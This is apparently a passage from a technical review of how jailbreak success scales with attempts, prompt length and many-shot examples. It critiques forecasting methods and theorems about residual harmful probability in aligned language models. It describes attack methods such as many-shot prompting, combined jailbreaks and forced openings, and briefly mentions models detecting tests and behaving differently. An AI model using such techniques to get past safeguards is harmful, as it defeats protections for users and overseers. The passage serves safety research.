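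Biroli tested the model on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He reports long extrapolations for two of them, fitting the model to at most 100 variations per request and predicting the unbroken share at up to 10,000. The predictions were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 2 for the beta law. On the smaller language model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 tries and differed in accuracy only once the unbroken share had fallen below one in 1,000. A beta fit would have worked as well for most purposes, but the measured exponent did drift, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

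Using a finite set of requests also distorts the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had reported that the power law eventually becomes an exponential. Biroli points out that this must happen with any average over a few hundred requests, because the hardest request eventually accounts for nearly all of the remaining average. When he took random subsets of his 400 requests, the change came later in the larger subsets, as this explanation predicts. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute a sudden drop at the end of such a curve to the model.

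The judge is a more serious weakness in these experiments. Biroli's main judge marked 4.4% of answers as harmful, while a second judge marked 0.3%. In a blind check, a human reader agreed with only 14% of the first judge's positive labels, against 79% of the second's. The forecasts remained accurate with the stricter labels, so the choice of judge changes the height of the curve but not its shape. The fitted rates are therefore not the rates of harm that people would find.

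The fits also suggest that alignment training suppressed Qwen2.5-7B's compliance with some requests far more than with others. The effective barrier averaged 0.72 in the base version (a median rate of about 49%) and 4.40 in the aligned version (about 1.2%). Its standard deviation grew more than fivefold, from 0.32 to 1.76. Applying the same reward difference to every request, as in the worked example of the KL formula, would have lowered the odds of compliance by the same factor everywhere. Biroli set the strength of the random changes separately for each model, so the two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable. But if the pattern is right, an average failure rate is less informative about an aligned model than about its base model.

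### Forecasting the worst new prompt

Deployment also brings prompts that no tester has tried, and the risk from these depends on the most dangerous prompts rather than the most resistant ones. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always causes a failure and the rest never do. The average failure rate is 10⁻⁴, but a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including none that cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues developed their forecasts for this problem. They measure the elicitation probability of each test prompt, which can be informative even when no sampled answer fails. In an ordinary test, a set of prompts whose highest probability is 10⁻⁶ looks the same as a perfectly safe set, but the measured probabilities show how quickly the maximum rises as the set grows.

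The extrapolation relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in large samples. For a wide range of distributions, these values follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume the highest scores follow one of these patterns, the Gumbel distribution. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score, plotted against that score, is then a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts.

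Every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. This factor is then three quarters, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 3 in 100,000, for 10,000 prompts and about 4 in 10,000 for 100,000 prompts.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 model-written prompts for each. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to treating −log p as log-normal. With this method, ordinary prompts largely determine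 the forecast for extreme ones.

The forecasts had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal baseline. They came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This second difference is perhaps more important to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because an underestimate makes the model look safer than it is.

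An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than 3.5 orders on average, or a factor of over 3,000. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. Only ten scores determine the line, and in a small set, some of those ten may not belong to the extreme tail.

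These figures measure the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, so they miss paraphrases. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. In some cases, every test prompt had an elicitation probability below 50%, but at least one later prompt had a probability above 50%. The forecast was above 50% in three quarters of these cases. The approach also worked for system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) that might lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option. On individual multiple-choice questions, the average error in forecasting the highest probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. This advantage mostly disappeared when they averaged over sets of ten questions.

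All the forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. The experiments guaranteed this because the researchers generated one pool of prompts and split it. Their extrapolations covered at most a thousandfold increase, but a deployed system may answer billions of prompts.

### Checking the assumption on real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested how much the distribution of conversations shifts for ordinary users. They simulated a deployment of GPT-5.4 using conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. To separate the sources of error, they also ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulated environment on conversations from its own real deployment. Differences between the two simulations would come from changes in the conversations, while differences between the second simulation and GPT-5.4's actual replies would come from flaws in the simulation, such as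 unrealistic web search results.

Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21, but with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Conversations from before a release were therefore a good guide to those after it, at least for one product and successive versions of similar models.

Researchers outside the company could make rough forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users held with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. However, the rates being forecast also changed over the life of a single model, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this.

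Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that the model is less likely to think it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real use. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it, and if it does, taking more samples will not make the measured p match p in deployment.

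Simulation is harder when a model acts through tools, because its next step depends on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the matching code, past tool results and read-only services, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. This suggests the simulated sessions were realistic, but it is weaker evidence that their failure rates will match those of real sessions.

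OpenAI has begun to use the method in its safety reviews before release, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The method suits failures frequent enough to be counted in a simulation. A simulation of one million conversations would have a 90% chance of missing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. Estimating that risk would require either deliberately oversampling risky conversations or extrapolating as Jones and colleagues do, which produces much larger errors.

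### Users who adapt

The forecasts above treat tries as draws from a fixed distribution. A person who reads each refusal and rewrites the next prompt changes that distribution with every try, so even an accurate starting rate can predict the outcome poorly. Suppose the first try has a success probability of 10⁻⁵ and each later one is 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. The chance of at least one success then reaches 63% in fewer than 100 tries, compared with about 100,000 if the rate had stayed at 10⁻⁵.

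Angell and colleagues, as described earlier, raised a single request's estimated elicitation probability more than 100,000-fold by rewording it. Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 random variations per request to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to comply with 74% of requests, but only 274 when they combined the variations with many-shot prompting. A forecast that was accurate for random variations alone would therefore have overestimated the number of tries an attacker needed by a factor of more than 20.

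In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack method was less successful than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. They warn that the fitted a and b apply only to one set of requests under one combination of method, model and judge. Jones and colleagues limit their claims to adversaries who don't adapt, and Biroli excludes methods that improve a prompt step by step.

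The forecasts can also work for more sophisticated attacks. Feng and colleagues tested a model trained to rewrite requests with varied strategies, and the beta law still predicted its success to within about 2 points. The forecast depends on the tester being able to run the same method and on each try starting afresh. It can then estimate how much a known attacker would gain from more computing power, but not how well a new method would work, because none of the earlier tries used that method.

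Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in live use and refitting the forecast as they change. This would catch gradual shifts in what people ask, and perhaps an attacker whose prompts improve slowly. It would give no warning before the failure if someone found a much better prompt in private and used it once.

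## The argument that any remaining probability can be brought out by a prompt

Forecasts from repeated sampling can't rule out that an untried prompt would bring out the behavior far more often. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves, under certain assumptions, that if alignment training makes a behavior rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it out, however small its remaining probability. If those assumptions held for real models, lowering that probability without eliminating it would never be enough to make a model safe.

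### What the theorem assumes

The framework gives every sentence a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for one kind of behavior, such as politeness. A model's score on a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it might write. The proof needs three premises.

The argument requires the model to be a mixture of a bad component and a good one, with a latent weight w above zero on the bad one. The mixture must describe the prompt as well as the answer, so this premise covers whole documents and conversations.

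The bad component must also stay bad under every prompt, meaning that the average score of its next sentence never rises above some negative number γ. If every sentence scored either −1 (bad) or +1 (good), a γ of −0.5 would mean that at least 75% of the component's next sentences were bad after any prompt.

Finally, each sentence must help to tell the two components apart. After the bad component has generated text of any length, the KL divergence between the two components' probabilities for the next sentence must on average be more than a number d, called the distinguishability.

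Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture by pointing to the training data. A model trained on many sources can be described as a mixture of those sources, which we can sort into a worse-behaved group and a better-behaved group.

### How long the prompt has to be

Under these premises, some prompt brings the model's score below γ + ε, for any positive ε we choose. The following number of sentences is enough:

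length = (1/d) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. When the model continues a prompt s, it is still a mixture of the same two components, but the prompt has changed their weights:

new odds of the bad component = (w / (1 − w)) × P_bad(s) / P_good(s)

A prompt that is much more likely under the bad component therefore shifts weight toward it. Text sampled from the bad component raises the log of these odds by more than d per sentence on average, so n sentences raise it by more than nd on average. At least one text must raise it by at least the average amount, so a suitable prompt exists. Any two scores differ by at most 2, so the model's score differs from the bad component's by at most twice the weight left on the good component. A prompt of the stated length pushes that weight below ε/4, so the two scores differ by less than ε/2, which is closer than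 the argument requires.

For ε = 0.1, the formula gives these lengths in sentences:

| Latent weight w | d = 1 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 22.1 | 4.4 |

With d fixed at 1, making the bad component a million times rarer adds about 14 sentences to the length of prompt that is guaranteed to work. But if the same training also raised d from 1 to 5, that length would fall from 8.3 sentences to 4.4. Raising d to about 2.7 would be enough to cancel the million-fold reduction. So even an exact value of w is not enough on its own to rank two models by this length.

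Training could plausibly change both numbers in this way. If a model becomes more consistently polite, its good component gives rude sentences less probability. A rude sentence in the prompt is then stronger evidence that the bad component is generating the text.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to common safeguards. A system prompt in the style of the good component counts as evidence for that component, so the prompt length guaranteed to bring out the disfavored behavior grows roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. The model's own well-behaved replies have the same effect in a conversation. Generating N answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only log(N)/d sentences to the guaranteed length, or about 1.4 sentences for 1,000 answers and a d of 5.

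### The experiment on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, an aligned model from Meta. Because nobody can extract the model's true components, they fine-tuned a copy on statements showing a bad behavior and used it as a stand-in for the bad component. The behaviors were attitudes, such as disagreeableness and opposition to immigration.

The researchers gave the chat model longer and longer texts written by the copy and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next sentences. In their theory, the divergence starts near log(1/w), falls by d with each sentence, and levels off near zero once the chat model is imitating the copy. For disagreeableness, a line fitted to the first three sentences gave a ratio of log(1/w) to d of about 3, so the chat model's behavior should change after about three sentences. They then classified the chat model's answers by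 hand, 32 after each sentence of ten texts, and found that its behavior changed after a similar number of sentences. A standard system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

Across their experiments, they estimate log(1/w) at 18 to 30, which puts w between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³. When they repeated the test on the base version of Llama 2 13B, they estimated d at 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that RLHF may lower w while raising d.

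The two models' behavior doesn't show the reversal seen in the worked example. The base model gave bad answers after a single sentence, when all of the chat model's answers were still good. Alignment training made the model harder to misalign in this test, despite the larger d. The text format also differed between the two models, since the base model's stand-in wrote plain lines of text and the chat model's wrote in a conversation format.

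This format made a large difference. In a separate measurement, a copy that wrote plain lines did not misalign the chat model, and the KL divergence between the two stayed at about 20 or more per sentence. That copy can't be a component of the chat model with any meaningful weight. If the bad component of a mixture has weight w, the mixture gives every text at least w times the probability the component gives it, so the average divergences over successive sentences can't add up to more than log(1/w). Five sentences at 20 each would require w to be at most exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

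The successful test exceeds the same limit. If the divergence falls in a straight line from log(1/w) to zero over three sentences, its values at the start of each sentence add up to twice log(1/w). The fitted w therefore can't be the weight of the copy in an exact mixture. Wolf and colleagues describe their estimates as approximations and acknowledge that the copy is not a true component. The ratio of 3 is still a useful measure of how quickly the chat model began to imitate the copy, but it is weak evidence about any latent weight.

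The classification also covered only the first sentence of each answer. Similarly, the theorem guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, while a harmful set of instructions may need dozens of sentences. Wolf and colleagues reply that the unit could be a paragraph instead of a sentence, with different values of w and d.

### Whether leftover probability implies a bad component

Wolf and colleagues describe their result as applying to any behavior with a nonzero probability. But their proof needs a component of the model's output distribution that has positive weight and stays bad, and a nonzero failure rate doesn't guarantee that one exists. Softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability, so if that were enough, the theorem would apply to all models and all behaviors.

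Consider a model that ignores its prompt and makes each sentence bad with probability 1%, independently of the others. No prompt can change this rate. Ten bad sentences in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and twenty have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. If the model contained a component that wrote only bad sentences, the component's weight could not exceed the probability of a run of bad sentences of any length, so it would have to be zero. The same reasoning rules out a component that writes mostly bad sentences, so the model's latent weight is zero even though its sampled failure rate is 1%.

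Real models do respond to their prompts, but they may also recover from bad behavior. Suppose a model has a good mode and a bad mode. Before each sentence, it has a 30% chance of leaving the bad mode if it is in it, and it rarely switches the other way. However strongly the prompt indicates the bad mode, the next sentence then has at most about a 70% chance of coming from it. A prompt can still raise the failure rate far above its starting value, but the highest rate it can produce depends on how likely the model is to recover, not on how rare the bad behavior was at first.

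The argument from training data doesn't show whether models recover. A source can be worse than average without being bad after every possible text, and a set of bad sources in the pretraining data may not remain a separate component after alignment training.

Wolf and colleagues also offer evidence from models' internal activations. For 100 kinds of behavior, they trained a simple classifier to separate good statements from bad ones using these activations, and its accuracy averaged 95.6% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. They then split the activations into a good part and a bad part and argue that the bad part contributes substantially to the output probabilities. Because softmax isn't linear, this doesn't follow from the split alone, and they need a further condition on the relative sizes of the two parts.

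Such a split concerns the probabilities for one next token. It doesn't show that a bad component would persist through later sentences, as the proof requires. A model could also represent rude and polite statements differently because it detects rudeness, without being likely to follow a rude statement with more rudeness. Wolf and colleagues call their mixture one analyzable way of modeling the several personas a language model can adopt, and they leave testing whether real models have this structure to later work.

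### A sufficient length is not a necessary one

The formula gives a prompt length that is enough to misalign the model, but a much shorter prompt may also work. If w is 10⁻⁸, a single sentence that is 10¹⁰ times as likely under the bad component as under the good one would raise the bad component's weight to about 99%. Lowering w increases the length that is guaranteed to work, but the theorem doesn't show that it increases the length an attacker needs. Wolf and colleagues claim more than they prove when they write that better-aligned models require longer prompts.

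Proving that claim would require a limit on how much evidence one sentence can provide. If no sentence could raise the log odds of the bad component by more than D, bringing it to even odds would take at least log((1 − w)/w)/D sentences. None of the three premises sets such a limit.

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt lengths are upper bounds, but argue that the bound is still practical because both the estimated and the observed lengths were only a few sentences. This shows that short prompts can work. However, both lengths came from texts written by a fine-tuned copy of the model, so we can't tell from their agreement whether other kinds of prompt would be shorter still.

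Models also can't read prompts of unlimited length. Wolf and colleagues note that the theorem could be restated for a finite context, and they suggest that limiting prompt length might provide some protection. If d stayed constant, the protection would be very weak. With d = 1 and ε = 0.1, a limit of 1,000 sentences would rule out the guaranteed prompt only if w were below about 10⁻⁴³³.

The limit matters more if later sentences provide less evidence than earlier ones. Wolf and colleagues show that the total evidence can still grow without bound if the amount each sentence adds shrinks slowly enough. For example, if the kth sentence contributed 1/√k as much evidence as the first, the sufficient length for a w of 10⁻⁸ would rise from about 22 sentences to about 140.

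But suppose the first sentence contributed 5 and each later one contributed half as much as the one before. The total could never exceed 10, so a typical text from the bad component would multiply that component's odds by at most exp(10), or about 22,000. This would raise a latent weight of 10⁻⁸ to only about 0.02%. The theorem would no longer guarantee a successful prompt, and a low starting weight would protect against typical texts of this kind, though an unusual text might provide more evidence than average.

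### Users' words and the model's words

Chat models pose another problem for the mixture. Alignment training mainly changes how a model answers, not how it predicts what users will write. In safety training, harmful requests often come before refusals, so the model may learn to refuse more often after hostile text from a user. In the mixture, however, hostile text from either the user or the model is evidence for the bad component, so it makes a bad answer more likely.

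A chat model's token probabilities still define a distribution over whole conversations, including the user's part. The theorem would apply if that distribution contained a component that stayed bad whoever was speaking, but nothing in alignment training ensures that such a component exists. Llama 2 resisted bad statements in one format but not another, which suggests that it doesn't treat all such statements as the same kind of evidence.

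Wolf and colleagues answer a related objection, that a component with a tiny weight could have no practical effect. They point out that the weight is tiny only before the prompt, and that the prompt can change it greatly. This is correct if the model updates on the prompt as a mixture would, but whether chat models do so is disputed.

In one idealized case, alignment training would have the same effect as lowering w. Suppose the base model were an exact mixture whose two components never gave the same answers, and training followed the KL-penalty formula with the same difference in reward on every prompt. The odds of a bad answer would then fall by the same factor on every prompt. A reduction by a factor of exp(10) would add 10/d sentences to the guaranteed length. But real training may not reduce the odds equally on every prompt.

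### Arguments that do not need a mixture

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion from different assumptions. They divide each prompt into a concept, the information it asks about, and a query, the wording around it. The concept determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes their probabilities. They assume that alignment training leaves harmful answers possible. An attacker can change only the query and shift the model's output probabilities by at most a fixed distance. The attack succeeds if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold p.

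Their argument is geometric and doesn't rely on accumulating evidence. Consider every possible way of assigning probabilities to n answers. If the share of these answers that are harmful is well above p, nearly all assignments give them a total probability above p. Unless training confines the model to a small region of very safe assignments, it will probably be in the harmful region or close enough for the attacker to push it there. Su and colleagues prove that the attacker's chance of success is at least:

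1 − c × (1 − Φ(a))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* grows with the number of harmful answers and with how far the attacker can shift the probabilities. The number *c* measures how heavily training concentrates models in the safest region, compared with spreading them evenly over all assignments. The chance of success is over the models that training might produce.

The result depends heavily on *c*, which nobody has measured. Suppose 100 of 1,001 possible answers are harmful and *p* is 5%. The paper's approximation for *a*, taken at face value, gives about 7.1 even for an attacker who can't shift the probabilities, which makes 1 − Φ(*a*) about 6 × 10⁻¹³. Unless *c* were around a trillion or more, the direct request alone would nearly always reach the threshold. Yet in Hughes and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only 0.6% of direct requests. For a model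 like that, *c* must be enormous, which is possible in a space with a thousand dimensions. The lower bound can then fall below zero, where it guarantees nothing because a probability can't be negative anyway.

Su and colleagues also criticize the KL penalty in RLHF because it pulls the model toward a starting model that gives harmful answers some probability. For harmful prompts, they propose comparing the new model on the original prompt with the starting model on a version that begins with an instruction to follow ethical standards.

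When applied to DPO, this change lowered the average attack success rate from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and from 28.4% to 20.9% on the first 100 requests in AdvBench, another such collection. These averages count direct requests as one of the attacks. A score for general helpfulness fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6. Softmax keeps every answer's probability above zero, so neither version of training could have removed any harmful answer. The improvement must have come from changing the probabilities of these answers, so how much probability remains does seem to matter in practice.

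The rate of compliance with direct requests still did not reliably predict how often the other attacks succeeded. On HarmBench, ordinary DPO reduced compliance with direct requests from 32.3% to 27.5% but raised the success rates of five of the ten attack methods by up to 4 percentage points. On AdvBench, neither DPO model complied with any direct request, yet the ten attack methods succeeded on average 31% of the time against the ordinary version and 23% against the modified one. The models always chose the most likely token in these tests, so both could score zero on direct requests while having quite different residual probabilities.

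More recent theory addresses other limits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates how much reward training can gain for a given KL divergence. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) examines whether a network can produce any chosen output given the right input, and distinguishes this from giving every output a nonzero probability. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁶ after every prompt would always be possible but never the model's most likely choice.

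Jiang and Haghtalab prove that in GPT-style networks, for almost any setting of the weights, every chosen set of final internal vectors has some input that produces it. The key step is to show that a common type of layer can produce any target output y. The layer normalizes its input x, computes a function of the result, and adds this to x. Normalization limits the size of the added part. An input x produces y if x equals y minus the added part, which itself depends on x. For any x in a large enough ball, y minus the added part is also in the ball, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some x solves the equation.

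The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained, so it applies equally to models with high and low residual probabilities. But the inputs it covers are arbitrary lists of numbers, whereas a text prompt can use only the fixed vectors that represent tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore say their theorems do not directly apply to attacks through prompts. By controlling the input numbers directly, they made GPT-2, an early language model, reproduce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 news article that could not have been in its training data.

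Proving that such an input exists also doesn't show that anyone could find it with a feasible amount of computation. To force a model to produce a complete harmful text, an attacker would already have to know the text, so they would gain no new information. Jiang and Haghtalab note, however, that an attacker may need to force only a short, known opening if the model is then likely to continue with harmful information the attacker didn't have.

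## Many-shot prompting and the difference between a prior and what can be learned in context

The theorem about prompt length guarantees that some text will bring out a rare behavior, but it doesn't show how quickly the behavior becomes more likely in a real model. Researchers can measure this with many-shot prompting, by adding examples of the behavior to the prompt and recording how its probability changes. Alignment training could lower the starting probability, or it could slow the rise as examples are added. A residual probability measured without examples gives only the starting value.

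### The power law and what training does to it

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five adopt the trait. Claude 2.0 consistently gave insulting, violent and deceitful answers after 256 examples, though five had no effect.

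They also measured the log probability of fixed harmful answers, which changes long before a sampled answer turns harmful. Averaged over requests, it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + floor

When the floor is zero, this is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Its intercept, log C, measures how improbable the harmful answer is after one example. The exponent α is the line's steepness and measures how fast the model picks up the behavior from further examples.

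Suppose the floor is zero, C is 10 and α is 0.5. After one example the harmful answer has a probability of exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, and after 100 examples it has a probability of exp(−1), or 37%. If training doubled C, the one-example probability would fall by another factor of 22,000, but the probability would still reach 37% after 400 examples. If training instead halved α, the one-example probability would not change, but the probability would take 10,000 examples to reach 37%.

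Anil and colleagues found that ordinary SFT and reinforcement learning raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. They then trained a model on harmless replies to prompts with up to ten bad examples and tested it on prompts with up to 30. The intercept rose again, and the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts had the same effect on a smaller version of Claude 2.0.

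A higher intercept is still useful when α is small, because it can push the required number of examples beyond what fits in the model's context. With an α of 0.1, doubling C multiplies that number by about 1,000. Anil and colleagues accept that this might be enough protection for models with a limited context, but they found that combining the examples with another kind of jailbreak could reduce the number needed. Changing the speaker labels also moved the intercept, with little effect on the slope, so the intercept depends on the format of the prompt as well as on the behavior.

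Learning from examples also followed power laws on harmless tasks, such as logic puzzles and trivia, and larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents. Anil and colleagues suspect that many-shot prompting relies on the same mechanisms. If so, a developer who lowered the exponent for harmful behavior might also make the model worse at learning useful tasks from a prompt.

### A law with a separate prior

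The power law describes the curve without explaining where its two numbers come from. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived an alternative from the assumption that the model uses Bayes' rule to infer which of several sources produced the examples. With two sources, one that shows the behavior and one that mostly doesn't, the law needs four numbers:

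- The prior ρ is the weight of the badly behaved source before any examples. It plays the same role as the latent weight w.
- P⁺ is the probability that the badly behaved source gives to an example of the behavior.
- P⁻ is the probability that the other source gives to the same example.
- The efficiency K is the number of ideal Bayesian updates that one example is worth. Real examples consist of many tokens and vary in how informative they are, so K need not be 1.

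After n examples, the probability that the model shows the behavior is:

P(n) = [ρ × (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) × (P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ × (P⁺)^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) × (P⁻)^(Kn)]

This is an average of P⁺ and P⁻, weighted by the model's current belief in each source. Every example multiplies the odds of the badly behaved source by (P⁺/P⁻)^K. The two sources therefore reach even odds after this many examples:

n = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) / (K × log(P⁺/P⁻))

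Let P⁺ be 0.8, P⁻ be 0.2 and K be 0.1. Each example then adds 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, to the log odds. A prior of 1% starts at log odds of −4.6, so about 33 examples overcome it. A prior of one in a million starts at −13.8, and about 100 examples overcome it. The other rows of the table start from the 1% case and change one number at a time:

| Case | Probability without examples | Examples to even odds | Final probability |
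|---|---|---|---|
| Prior of 1% | 20.6% | 33 | 80% |
| Prior of one in a million | 20.0% | 100 | 80% |
| P⁻ lowered to 0.02 | 2.8% | 12 | 80% |
| P⁺ lowered to 0.4 | 20.2% | 66 | 40% |
| K lowered to 0.05 | 20.6% | 66 | 80% |

Cutting the prior on the worse-behaved source from 1% to one in a million triples the number of examples needed to elicit the disfavored behavior. But it lowers the probability of that behavior without examples only from 20.6% to 20.0%, because nearly all of that probability comes from the better-behaved source. A tester would need about 36,000 answers from each model to separate the two rates by two standard errors.

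Lowering P⁻, by contrast, makes the behavior much rarer when the prompt contains no examples, but fewer examples are then enough to produce it because the two sources are easier to distinguish. A model with a lower residual probability can therefore be more or less resistant to many-shot prompting, depending on which number training changed.

The law also makes strong assumptions. It treats all examples as identical and independent, so the hundredth counts as much as the first and their order makes no difference. It also assumes that the badly behaved source never recovers, which is one of the premises of the prompt-length theorem.

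### Small models trained on known sources

Arora and colleagues first tested the law in a setting where they knew the true prior. They trained small GPT-2-style networks on artificial text drawn equally from five sources. Each source was a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols that depend on the current state. When they fitted the law to the networks' learning curves, the five priors were roughly equal, matching the sources' equal shares of the training text. Longer examples, which carry more information, gave a higher K.

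They then used SFT to train the networks further on text from only one of the sources. A little training shifted the prior toward that source but left most of the networks' knowledge of the other four intact, so examples in the prompt could still bring the disfavored sources back. More training also damaged that knowledge and eventually suppressed the disfavored sources even when the prompt contained many examples. Larger networks needed more training before this happened.

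DPO had a broader effect, changing the per-example probabilities of all five sources. In each training pair, the better answer came from the favored source and the worse one from one of the others. Training still lowered the favored source's per-example probability, which Arora and colleagues recognize as a known failure of DPO (the likelihood displacement described earlier).

The fitted numbers become less reliable as training continues. Arora and colleagues measure error as the root mean squared difference between predicted and actual probabilities, divided by the average actual probability. For the eight-layer network, the Bayesian law's error rose from 0.028 after the least SFT to 0.112 after the most, and the competing laws' errors were just as large. The evidence that light training mainly changes the prior is therefore stronger than any estimate of how heavy training affects the prior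 and knowledge separately.

An even simpler experiment also shows suppressed behavior returning. In *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning Through Finetuning*, Wilcoxson, Svendgård and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.2-million-parameter network to predict points on a curve from other points on it. They then fine-tuned it to "refuse" high values by replacing any value above a threshold with the threshold itself. When they filled the context with points that weren't capped, the network's predictions increasingly exceeded the threshold too. The network had no personas or notion of harm, so many-shot reversal doesn't require either. Wilcoxson and colleagues acknowledge that the link to language models is only a similarity in behavior.

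### Llama before and after alignment

For a comparison on real text, Arora and colleagues fitted their law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using personality questions about three malign traits and harmful requests from HarmBench. For the HarmBench requests, they measured only the probability of a fixed opening phrase that complies with the request, not the probability of a full harmful answer.

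The instruction-tuned version had a lower prior on all the unsafe behaviors. But with enough examples, the weight on the badly behaved source rose to nearly one in both versions. Arora and colleagues conclude that alignment reduced the prior probability of harmful behavior but not how easily the model learns it in context.

Their fitted values support a weaker conclusion:

| Behavior | K, base | K, aligned | P⁺, base | P⁺, aligned |
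|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |

The ranges for the personality traits cover both the trait and its opposite, because Arora and colleagues fitted the two together.

If alignment had changed only the prior, K and P⁺ would be the same in both versions of the model. On the personality questions, K fell by more than half and P⁺ rose. These changes have opposite effects on how much evidence each example carries, so each might carry more or less than before, depending on P⁻. On HarmBench, P⁺ fell from 0.85 to 0.39, which means that even when the model assigns probability 1 to the badly behaved source, the law gives the complying opening a probability of only 39%. Alignment therefore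 seems to have changed what the model has learned to do as well as its prior.

We can't put much weight on the HarmBench values, though, because the law fits those data poorly. Across the seven instruction-tuned models that Arora and colleagues tested, its error on HarmBench ranged from 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.2 for Gemma 2B, so the typical miss for Gemma was larger than the average probability. On the personality questions, the error never exceeded 0.11. The comparison does show that both versions of Llama eventually learned the unsafe behaviors from examples, but it is much weaker evidence about which of the law's parameters alignment left unchanged.

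### How well the laws forecast

A developer would want to predict the result of a long prompt from the results of prompts with only a few examples. Arora and colleagues tested this on the artificial data by fitting each law to the first 5% of the curve and predicting the rest. The average error was 0.049 for the Bayesian law, 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve, which is S-shaped.

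This lead disappeared with slightly more data. Extrapolating from the first 10% of the curve gave an average error over the five network sizes of about 0.044 for the Bayesian law and 0.042 for the power law. The lead also depended on simplifying the Bayesian law. A version that fitted every per-example probability separately matched the full curves more closely, but had the largest error, 0.182, when extrapolating from 5% of the points. It had enough free parameters to fit the early points in many ways, most of which were wrong for the rest of the curve.

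None of the three laws clearly fit the seven real models best. When fitted to the full curves, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, the logistic curve 0.160 and the power law 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say that their results are compatible with Bayesian inference but don't prove that language models perform it, because laws with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

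The choice of law still affects what we can infer from a residual probability. The power law becomes infinite at zero examples, so its intercept describes the probability after one example and is only a proxy for the probability with none. The Bayesian law has a finite value at zero examples, but that value depends on P⁺ and P⁻ as well as the prior. Under either law, the residual probability alone is not enough to calculate the rest of the curve.

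### Shifting the prior without training

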